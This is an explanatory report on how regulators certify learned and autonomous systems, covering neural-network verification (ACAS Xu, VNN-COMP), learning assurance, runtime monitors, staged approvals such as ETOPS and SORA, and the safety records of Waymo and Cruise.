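The FAA and NASA have studied an alternative in which the developer, instead of following a fixed process, argues that the system has three properties: the stated requirements capture what people want, the system meets them, and anything else it does is harmless. The FAA calls the last property innocuity and considers it the largest challenge for AI. A reviewer can find extra behavior in hand-written code by looking for lines without a requirement, but this method doesn't work for a neural network because none of its weights has a corresponding requirement.

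### Proving properties of a small network

For very small networks, mathematical proof can fill part of the gap. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It used a table listing the best advice for each combination of sensor measurements, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained a prototype set of 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together they took up less than 3 megabytes.

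Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove that these networks behave sensibly. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network applies. That network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Each network has 300 nodes in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

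Each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If we knew which case applied at every node, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard method could check it. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

The researchers' program, Reluplex, avoids trying them all. It looks for an input that would violate a property, starting from a guess that breaks some of the nodes' rules and repairing the breaches one by one. It splits the problem into two cases only when it has repaired the same node five times. It also calculates the range of each node's sum. If the sum must lie between −3 and −1, for example, the node always passes on zero and needs no further attention. After splitting on about 10% of the nodes, the program could often settle the rest this way. If it rules out every case, no input violates the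 property.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | True for all |
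| With an intruder close by and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | True |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

The last result exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

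### What a proof guarantees

A proof covers every input in the stated range, which no amount of testing can do. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give dangerous advice in an encounter that was not simulated.

But a proof is only as useful as the property it proves. In the table, 35 networks failed the second check. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable. The property had been too strict. If it had instead been too weak to exclude something dangerous, the proof would have been falsely reassuring. People still have to choose the properties. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, note that it isn't possible to translate written standards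 into formal specifications that a tool could check.

The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only one piece of advice at a time, but whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a sequence of advice, how fast the drone can turn, what the intruder does and whether the sensors measured the distance correctly. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) note more generally in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a guarantee applies to the model, not to the actual system. Reluplex also rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result.

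ACAS Xu was an unusually favourable case. Its inputs have a physical meaning, so "directly ahead" is a range of angles. The engineers also had a complete table of right answers to compare the networks with. The camera network on the hypothetical drone has no such table, and nobody can define what counts as an aircraft using ranges of pixel values.

One research group partly got round this by joining a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera to a second network that generates the camera's pictures. The combined network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A property about position and heading is easy to write down, but a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, wet tarmac at dusk.

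### How far verification has scaled

Researchers have compared verification tools at an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists the ACAS Xu networks, but it also lists image classifiers with 3.6 million parameters and one with 138 million, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. A network can be listed even if no tool verified it, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing for that problem.

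The properties for image networks are also much narrower. Most concern a single photograph and require the network to give the same answer when any of the pixels change by up to a small amount. A proof of such a property covers a huge number of nearly identical pictures, but if the photograph shows an aircraft, the proof doesn't cover a picture of that aircraft taken a second later.

Even this narrow property is hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to make such proofs possible. The winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each photograph. These are the results for the three larger networks:

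| Photographs | Largest change to each pixel, on a scale of 255 | Correct on the original photograph | Proved correct for every permitted change | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

A network that misclassifies one in seven small photographs is too inaccurate for avoiding collisions, and the network that had to withstand larger changes was far less accurate. With current training methods, developers who want networks they can prove more about may have to accept lower accuracy.

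Large language models are even harder to verify. Most use a design called the transformer, and the competition's two image transformers have only two or three layers because the researchers shrank them to make verification feasible. Its sentence-classification networks have about 4,000 parameters and take 30 numbers as input instead of text. A large language model has billions of parameters, and it would be hard to write down a useful property to verify for most of what people ask it to do. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, don't expect formal proofs of safety at this stage even for the complex networks in automated cars.

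The tools make mistakes too. In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a claimed violation. An unfinished tool did so 955 times. The winner did so once and solved 3,164 problems. The runner-up, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (an AI model wrote code to their instructions), had no recorded errors. An aviation authority would want reasons to trust any of these tools before accepting its proofs. In the long term, the organisers want the tools to produce proofs that others can check.

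Retraining also makes transfer harder. According to Ullrich and colleagues, developers can't validate a general network once and then adapt it to a particular task, because the adaptation changes the weights and makes the earlier proofs obsolete. If the airliner manufacturer retrains the drone's network, it has to prove every property again, but it can reuse the list of properties and the verification tool. The second round should therefore take much less human effort, though not necessarily less computing time.

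### Data and testing in place of traceability

Because proofs cover so little of what a perception network does, regulators and standards bodies have turned to the data and the training process. They call this approach learning assurance, which the FAA describes as the confidence and evidence that an algorithm created by learning from data meets its requirements.

For the hypothetical camera network, the developer might begin with the requirement to detect 99.9% of light aircraft at one kilometre in daylight. From this the developer derives requirements for the data, such as which types of aircraft the pictures must show and against what backgrounds. The developer withholds some of the pictures from the people who train the network and tests the finished network on them, then tests it again on the aircraft's own computer. The chain now runs from the requirement through the data to measured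 performance, without including the weights.

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) divides this work into six stages. The developer decides what the component must contribute to the system's safety, sets its safety requirements, manages the data, trains the network, verifies it and deploys it. Each stage produces part of a safety case, so an assessor can see, for instance, why the developer considered the pictures of hazy skies sufficient. AMLAS is voluntary guidance and isn't specific to aviation. A company that follows it still needs a regulator's approval.

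Europe is writing learning assurance into law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work with them. The consultation closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published a new version of its concept paper that covers what the agency calls advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

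EASA therefore moves from systems that advise people to systems that act without them, while the FAA moves from systems whose failures have minor effects to systems whose failures can kill people. Experience with one progression doesn't replace experience with the other, because even a system that only gives advice can cause a catastrophe if the pilot has no time to question it.

The SAE/EUROCAE standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to give manufacturers an agreed way to develop learned components. The FAA's 2024 roadmap gave no completion date for it. The August 2025 draft went only as far as level C, and a final version may have come out since.

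Individual projects have moved ahead of the general rules. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. AVweb's September account doesn't mention such an approval, which is weak evidence that it hadn't happened by then.

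These methods are probably the best available approach to certifying a camera network, but their evidence is statistical, so the rule of three limits how low a failure rate they can support. Good data management makes the results more trustworthy, but thousands of pictures still can't show that the failure rate is as low as one in a billion.

### Learned and learning systems

Everything so far concerns what the FAA calls learned systems, whose networks stay fixed in service. A system still counts as learned if the manufacturer collects pictures from flights, retrains the network on the ground and releases a new version, because somebody can examine each version before it flies. The FAA recognises that this limits how often a company can issue updates. It wants assurance methods to include a proportionate way of checking revisions, similar in spirit to the FDA's change control plans.

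A learning system changes during operation. For example, a drone might adjust its own network after every flight. If its lens were scratched, it might learn to ignore a dark spot in the picture, and it would still ignore that spot after a mechanic replaced the lens. Nobody could examine every version, because each drone would have a different one every day. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to address the learning process, and suggests that new regulations might require active monitoring or repeated certification. For now, it gives such systems a lower priority.

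Evidence about a network that is fixed after training would carry over poorly to one that keeps learning, because the manufacturer of a learning system has to show that no permitted change could make the network dangerous. The data practices are still useful, and so is a tested starting version that the drone can return to.

Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, so the distinction is less sharp than it looks. ACAS Xu's advice depends partly on its earlier advice. Ullrich and colleagues point out that the behaviour of some larger networks also depends on the data they receive in operation. An inspector who knows that the weights haven't changed still has to ask what the system stores between decisions.

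### Climbing from low to high assurance levels

The FAA's plan to begin with low-criticality functions and work upwards makes most sense as a way to build practical skills. A company that takes a network through approval at level D has to specify its data, find mislabelled pictures, keep the test set separate and record which version of the data produced which network. An airliner's network needs the same work. The regulator's staff also learn what to ask for. The FAA has hired several certification specialists with AI experience, and people who have found gaps in one set of training data will probably find them faster in the next.

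At level D, DO-178C doesn't require developers to trace code to low-level requirements. Machine learning breaks this tracing, so a level D project can succeed without anyone solving that problem. Level C does require the tracing, so the step from D to C is a much better test of the FAA's plan than the first few approvals at level D.

The amount of testing also changes. The usual target for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times stricter than the one for major failures, which lead to level C, so showing that a system meets it takes 10,000 times as many failure-free hours.

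Mild failures may also go unnoticed. If a network recommends a slightly wrong cruising altitude, the aircraft burns more fuel but lands safely, and perhaps nobody investigates. A network could therefore have a clean record at level D only because nobody noticed its failures.

Regulators could get more out of the early projects by trying demanding verification methods on low-risk functions. Collins Aerospace has supplied the verification competition with networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate how long a mechanical part will last, mainly to help plan maintenance. The properties to check include whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings vary slightly and whether it moves in the right direction as they shift. A wrong estimate might only mean that a mechanic is sent out too early, but the same techniques could be needed for a critical function. The extra checks would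 add cost, and the FAA doesn't want to burden low-risk projects with unnecessary work, so somebody other than the applicant might have to pay for them.

### Monitors with a simple backup

Engineers can sometimes avoid having to certify a learned network by making safety depend on something simpler. Suppose a learned planner chooses a drone's route, and the drone must never leave a test area. A separate monitor checks the drone's position. If the drone gets too close to the boundary, the monitor disconnects the planner and hands control to a short conventional program that brakes and hovers.

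The engineers have to calculate how far from the boundary the monitor must act. Suppose the drone can't exceed 20 metres per second, the handover takes up to half a second, and the drone brakes at no less than 4 metres per second squared. In the worst case it travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and another 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres before it stops. If its position could be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor must act at least 65 metres from the boundary. The drone then stays within the boundary, whatever route the planner picks, as long as the monitor, position sensor, brakes and backup program all work. Engineers can certify those parts by conventional methods.

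In this arrangement the planner's assurance comes from simpler parts, at least for staying inside the area. Aviation practice already accepts this principle. Where the combined failure of two independent parts would be catastrophic, ARP4754A lets engineers develop one to level A and the other to a lower level, though no lower than C. The first issue of the draft standard for learned components goes up to level C, so the combination could be practical quite soon.

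The backup must be able to keep the system safe from every state in which it might take over. The monitor must not rely on the learned part, or share with it a sensor or power supply whose failure would disable both. Engineers must also be able to define the danger in terms of something the monitor can measure. The FAA lists this approach, which it calls runtime assurance, as a research topic and asks why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety. For the drone, the reason is that a backup that only brakes and hovers is safe but can't inspect a power line. In other cases, asking the question might reveal that the backup can't guarantee as much as its designers claim.

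If the backup sometimes fails, safety also depends on how often the learned planner triggers a handover. Suppose the planner triggers one every 100 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail once in 100,000 handovers. The drone then leaves the area once every 10 million hours. If a retrained planner triggers ten times as many handovers, the drone leaves the area ten times as often, even though the monitor hasn't changed. So the company can't freely retrain the planner just because the monitor is certified.

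Adding a safety system can also create a hazard. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous car with a function that braked sharply when the car strayed from its planned path and came too near an obstacle. Another function limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the car couldn't steer fast enough and drifted towards the barrier. The braking function then slowed the car, which limited the steering even more, and the car could stutter in the middle of an intersection. Each function was simple, and later analysis found that the cause was an unfortunate choice of parameters, not a flaw in the basic design. Certifying the braking function on its own would not have revealed the problem.

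Monitors help least with perception. A monitor can block a dangerous command, but it can't react to an aircraft that no sensor has reported. Ullrich and colleagues discuss programs that compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ. These may catch unfamiliar weather, but they can miss the network's failure to detect something in an ordinary-looking picture. An independent radar would be a better check if it could detect everything the camera must. On the airliner, the conventional collision-avoidance system already covers aircraft with a working transponder, a radio that reports an aircraft's position. The camera network would be most valuable for spotting aircraft without one, but the conventional system provides no data on those aircraft to check the network against.

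## Widening permitted operation in stages

A regulator who can't yet approve a system for every condition can approve it for a few and add more later. The operator starts with a narrow permission, such as daytime drone flights over one farm, and records what happens. The regulator says in advance what results the operator needs to move to the next step, so that neither side can lower the requirement after seeing the results. If a later step goes badly, the regulator withdraws permission for that step.

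When permitted operation widens in stages, the old record only has to support a slightly wider permission each time. But a stage is useful only if it tests what the next stage will depend on. Aviation's best example met this condition unusually well.

### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

From 1953, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. Jet engines later became much more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly twin-engine aircraft straight across oceans. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed the limit to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes for flights to Europe in 1985, and 180 minutes in 1988. The programme became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations.

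The FAA tied the longer limits to how often engines shut down in flight. The airworthiness rules in its *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* give the rates in the first three columns below. The last column is a simple calculation, not the FAA's risk model.

| Maximum flying time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | One shutdown in | Rough chance, per flight hour, of losing both engines before landing |
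|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours | 1 in 420 million |
| Over 180 minutes (here 240) | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours | 1 in 1.25 billion |

Suppose each engine shuts down at a rate of *r* per hour. With two engines, the first shutdown occurs at a rate of 2*r* per flight hour. The chance that the other engine then fails during a diversion of *T* hours is about *rT*, so the risk of losing both engines is about 2*r*²*T* per flight hour. Doubling the diversion time doubles this risk, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter. The stricter limits on shutdown rates therefore more than made up for the longer diversions.

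The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both would undermine that assumption, so ETOPS airlines need special procedures for working on both engines.

An aircraft type normally needed 250,000 engine-hours in service before the FAA would assess it. At the 120-minute rate, that means about 12 shutdowns, and at the 180-minute rate about five. These counts are small, but they are enough to estimate the shutdown rate roughly without waiting for a crash.

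The FAA also set conditions for moving between the steps. A type with a shutdown rate between 0.02 and 0.05 could still get 120-minute approval, but the manufacturer had to list fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. After a year of 120-minute service, the type became eligible for 180 minutes. Airlines had to qualify separately. An airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly at 120 minutes, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly at 180.

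After approving a type, the FAA monitors its shutdown rate across the world fleet. If the rate rises above the target, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can withdraw the approval. Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its level in the 1980s.

ETOPS suited this method because engineers knew the main hazard in advance and could measure it directly. The aircraft also stayed the same between steps. An engine runs much the same way 170 minutes from an airport as 110 minutes away, so the shutdown rate from the earlier step was good evidence for the later one.

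Even so, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) states that its safety findings never rested on engine reliability alone. A cargo fire has longer to burn during a longer diversion, however well the engines are running, so the fire suppression system must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The aircraft also needs at least three independent sources of electrical power, and the diversion airport must have suitable weather and rescue services. The FAA had to check these requirements separately because years of reliable engines would not have revealed a fire suppression system that ran out too soon.

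The agency later stopped requiring a service record. For the Boeing 777, it introduced a process that let a manufacturer get approval before the aircraft had carried any passengers. The manufacturer had to show that it had removed the causes of shutdowns and diversions found on its earlier aircraft. It also had to fly the longest permitted diversions, including some on one engine, and track every problem. The FAA similarly let airlines qualify without a year's experience with the particular aircraft and engine, and by 2008 it had granted most of the later airline approvals this way.

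The early steps produced evidence about particular aircraft and also showed the industry which faults cause diversions. For a new aircraft, that knowledge was more useful than the old aircraft's flight hours.

### Permitting one use and place at a time

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general version of staged approval. Under this proposal, a regulator keeps a list of permitted pairs of use and context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb, and adds or removes pairs as the evidence changes. The paper compares this to how the FDA approves a drug for a limited use first and broadens the approval after further studies.

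The developer first describes the parts of the system, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each, and how much variation it must withstand. Any of these, including the design, can change later. Bakirtzis and colleagues think this is an advantage over ordinary certification, which often takes the design as fixed and tests it late, when changes are expensive.

Testing then has three stages:

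- **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or a computer model. The developer checks that the parts do what they should and looks for situations that could cause trouble.
- **Transitional testing** takes place under close control, for example in an industrial park with little public traffic or in a detailed simulation connected to the real hardware. The testers deliberately put the system into difficult situations to find out where it fails.
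- **Confirmatory testing** takes place in real use, within the permitted pairs, with heavy monitoring that the developer can reduce over time. It can also reveal that the system works as its designers intended but not as its users want.

A developer who finds something unexpected at any stage may have to return to an earlier one. This makes the proposal more realistic than a process that only moves forward, since failures in use often show that the original model was incomplete.

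Their example is a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. If the drone loses its radio link, it must land where it is, and it might land on the robot. In a city, dense buildings of concrete and steel weaken the signal, so the drone loses its link more often than in a suburb.

The model reduces the area to a grid of road intersections. At each step, the drone loses its link with probability *p*₁, and a grounded drone regains it with probability *p*₂. A program looks for the way of flying most likely to complete the delivery without landing on the robot.

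At first the designers know neither probability, so they assume that the two are equal, and the model gives a success rate of at least about 93%. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers use the model to calculate the success rate for each combination of values. They might then permit flights only where *p*₁ is no more than 0.15. A suburb might meet that limit, but flights in a city might require more transmitters or a better radio on the drone.

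The designers could instead have the drone wait on flat roofs and cross the street only when it is safe. In the model this works for any values of *p*₁ and *p*₂, but the drone may wait so long that its battery becomes a new concern.

Bakirtzis and colleagues offer the grid only as an illustration, and a 93% success rate would be far too low for a real delivery service. The example is useful mainly because the limit applies to link loss, which, like an engine shutdown, is common enough to measure. If each step is an independent trial, 19 steps without losing the link are enough to show with 95% confidence that *p*₁ is below 0.15. In a real city the steps would not be independent, because the same few streets would block the signal every time, so the operator would have to test many different streets.

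The limit on *p*₁ accounts only for the danger included in the model, not for gusts between tall buildings or a pedestrian standing where the drone comes down. The engineers behind ETOPS knew from decades of airline experience why aircraft divert, but a company flying its first drones over a city has much less experience to draw on. Transitional testing is meant to find the missing dangers, but it is hard to say in advance how many difficult situations the testers should try before stopping.

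*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) suggests certifying a drone for rural flights in daylight and later extending the approval to more populated areas or to night flights. The regulator could restrict or revoke the approval if performance got worse. The two extensions need different evidence, since darkness affects what the drone's cameras can detect, while a town puts more people under the drone. If the regulator permitted both at once, it would also be harder to tell which change had caused any new problem.

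### Grading drone flights by risk

Many aviation authorities already use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that links a drone's flight permission to its surroundings. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it. Europe uses it for flights that are too risky for the simplest drone rules but don't need the full certification of a passenger aircraft.

The operator works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. An air risk class reflects the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two classes together determine a level from I to VI, and the higher the level, the more the operator has to show about the drone's design, maintenance and crew. At the low levels, the operator only has to declare that it meets some of the requirements. At higher levels, it has to supply evidence, and an independent body has to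 check that evidence for the most demanding requirements.

Under version 2.5 of SORA, published in 2024, an inspection drone two metres across is in ground risk class 4 when it flies over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and in class 7 when it flies over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. With typical air traffic at low altitude, the farmland flight is assigned level III and the city flight level VI.

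Each level corresponds to a target for how rarely the operator may lose control of the flight, from once in 1,000 flight hours at level III to once in a million at level VI. By the rule of three, about 3,000 hours without losing control would support the farmland target, but the city target would take about three million. If the operator relied on flight hours alone, a record that met the farmland target would therefore provide only a thousandth of the hours needed for the city, even if the city were no harder to fly in.

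The operator can also reduce the risk directly, for example by fitting a parachute. With strong enough evidence that it works, including at low heights where it would have little time to open, the parachute can lower the ground risk class by two. That would bring this city flight down to level IV and its target to once in 10,000 hours.

Under SORA, operators don't have to start at the lowest level. An operator with enough evidence can apply for level IV without having flown at level III. SORA is therefore a way to decide how much evidence each stage needs, and the operator has to work out whether an earlier stage can supply any of it.

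### Raising the speed limit for automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on a motorway while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. When countries adopted it in 2020, it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and traffic in opposite directions is separated. In practice, this limited the system's use to motorway traffic jams. In June 2022 the countries agreed to raise the limit to 130 km/h and allow automatic lane changes, and the amendment took effect in January 2023.

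This was a large step. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, compared with 28 metres from 60 km/h, and its sensors have to detect a stationary lorry from even further away. Stopping in the lane is also much more dangerous when the cars behind are travelling at motorway speed.

The slower cars had provided almost no evidence about any of this. Honda had begun leasing 100 cars with a similar system in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes put its system on sale in Germany in 2022, only a month before the vote. The first stage had shown that a manufacturer could get such a car approved, but there had hardly been time to build a useful safety record.

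The amendment instead relied on new technical requirements, including sensors that can detect far enough ahead for the speed. In that respect it resembles the 777's approval more than the early ETOPS steps. The new speed was only an upper limit, and each manufacturer still had to get its own system approved. Mercedes raised its system's speed more gradually, getting German approval for 95 km/h in December 2024.

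UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which was due for a vote in June 2026. Regulation 157 specifies which manoeuvres a car may perform and how it must perform them. The draft instead requires a safety case for whatever ODD the manufacturer chooses, along with track and road tests, an audit of the company's safety management, and reports from cars in service. Manufacturers can extend a system to city streets more easily under the draft, because nobody has to amend the regulation first. But the approval authority has to judge for itself whether the evidence from one ODD is good enough for the next.

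### Waymo's expansion from city to city

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the longest public record of staged expansion on the road. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo opened its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In each city, its driverless mileage was below 150,000 in the first year and then grew into the millions.

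Over those first-year distances, average human drivers would have averaged less than one injury crash in each city, so Waymo's early crash record could not have shown whether it was doing better or worse than they would. To begin operating, the company had to rely on other evidence, such as simulation and driving with a human supervisor. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public service, but it did not tie these to a published crash rate as ETOPS was tied to a shutdown rate.

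The later record is much more informative. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

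| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Applying Phoenix's 71% reduction to San Francisco would have predicted 1.94 injury crashes per million miles there, nearly three times the actual figure. Waymo's Phoenix rate would have been a better estimate for San Francisco, but too low for Los Angeles. The small variation is encouraging for Waymo's next city, as long as that city resembles these five. None of them gets much snow, for example, so the table can't show how the cars drive in it.

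The result depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the human benchmark. It uses police crash records and total mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to police, estimated at 32% nationally. The true figure may vary by city.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They ignored damage that mattered only because the car carried expensive sensors. Across all companies, only 22% of the 736 crashes they kept met or might have met this test.

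The IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that these cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little by then, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

The 35% figure and Waymo's own 90% figure for San Francisco measure different things over different periods. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes without injuries and compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area. Waymo compares itself with drivers in the parts of the city where it operates, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. Both comparisons favour Waymo, so the direction of the result seems reliable, but the exact percentage is less certain than it appears in the company's table.

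Some of the difference in injuries may also arise because Waymo's cars often drive without passengers, so fewer people are on board to get hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The airbag figures are less open to this objection. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand won't be possible as fleets grow, and that they could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies published little or no mileage.

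### Freeways and school buses

Waymo's city record covers a limited set of roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) cautioned that the cars had driven only on urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance. The IIHS comparison leaves out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Waymo began driverless freeway trips for its employees around Phoenix in January 2024, and opened them to the public in three regions in November 2025. Waymo's record in cities was good evidence that the software could follow lanes and react to other cars. But city driving at 25 mph could not show how well it would detect a tyre lying in the road at 65 mph, or whether it could reach the shoulder after a sensor failed. Nearly two years of trips with employees let Waymo look for such problems while exposing fewer people to them. To measure safety on freeways,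 Waymo needs a separate comparison with human drivers there. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so adding freeway miles to the city total would make the cars look safer even if their driving had not improved.

A different kind of gap appeared on streets where Waymo was already driving. In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed one of its cars going around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 similar cases since the start of the school year. Waymo changed its software in November and filed a recall of about 3,000 cars in December. The district said at least five of the cases happened after an earlier fix. Federal accident investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026.

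The crash record could not have revealed that the cars were failing to stop for school buses, because they hit no one, though a child might have stepped out the next time. In Austin, the cases came to light through the school district's bus cameras rather than the operator's own monitoring. Waymo could have counted these events itself if it had anticipated them, but then it might also have trained the cars to stop. Before more cars are allowed in a new city, it would make sense to ask its schools, police and fire services what they have seen, rather than wait for the crash figures.

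### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded in San Francisco at about the same time as Waymo. It published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers. In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

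On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. An engineering report that Cruise commissioned found that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's earlier driving had provided evidence about how often its cars hit things, but much less about what a car would do immediately after running someone over, because that had hardly ever happened. Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor collision because it clears the road for other traffic, so many successful attempts could have made the manoeuvre look safe. It was dangerous only when someone was under the car. If somebody had thought to test a car with a dummy underneath, the test could have exposed the fault at any stage, without millions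 of miles of driving.

The case also shows the limits of reducing the size of a fleet. Halving the number of cars roughly halves the chance of such an accident on a given day, but it doesn't correct a fault that nobody has found. The DMV had responded sensibly to the fire engine collision, but it could only base its restrictions on the problems it knew about.

After the accident, the DMV said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging at first and that the department had learned of it from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

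Outsiders had little chance of judging Cruise's record before that. Teoh and colleagues later classed 35% of Cruise's reported crashes as police-reportable or possibly so, compared with 18 to 19% for other companies. This doesn't show that Cruise crashed more often, because having fewer minor crashes would also raise the share. The researchers would have needed Cruise's mileage to tell the difference. A regulator who plans to widen a permission in stages can require full mileage and incident reports as a condition of the first stage, and treat missing information as a reason not to grant the next.

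### Software updates between stages

ETOPS approvals apply to a specific configuration. The aircraft's flight manual must state that the approval holds only if the airline follows a named document on configuration, maintenance and procedures. If the manufacturer changes the design, the FAA can see which approved standard the change affects. A driverless car company may replace its software many times between its first city and its fifth, so the record that qualifies a car for the next stage may come from earlier versions of the software.

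Waymo approves each software release through its own safety process before deploying it, but its public crash figures combine many releases. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes over 170 million miles, and later a 95% reduction over 271.3 million. This suggests that the updates in between did not make the cars much worse on average, but a bad release that Waymo quickly replaced could have too small an effect on the total to notice.

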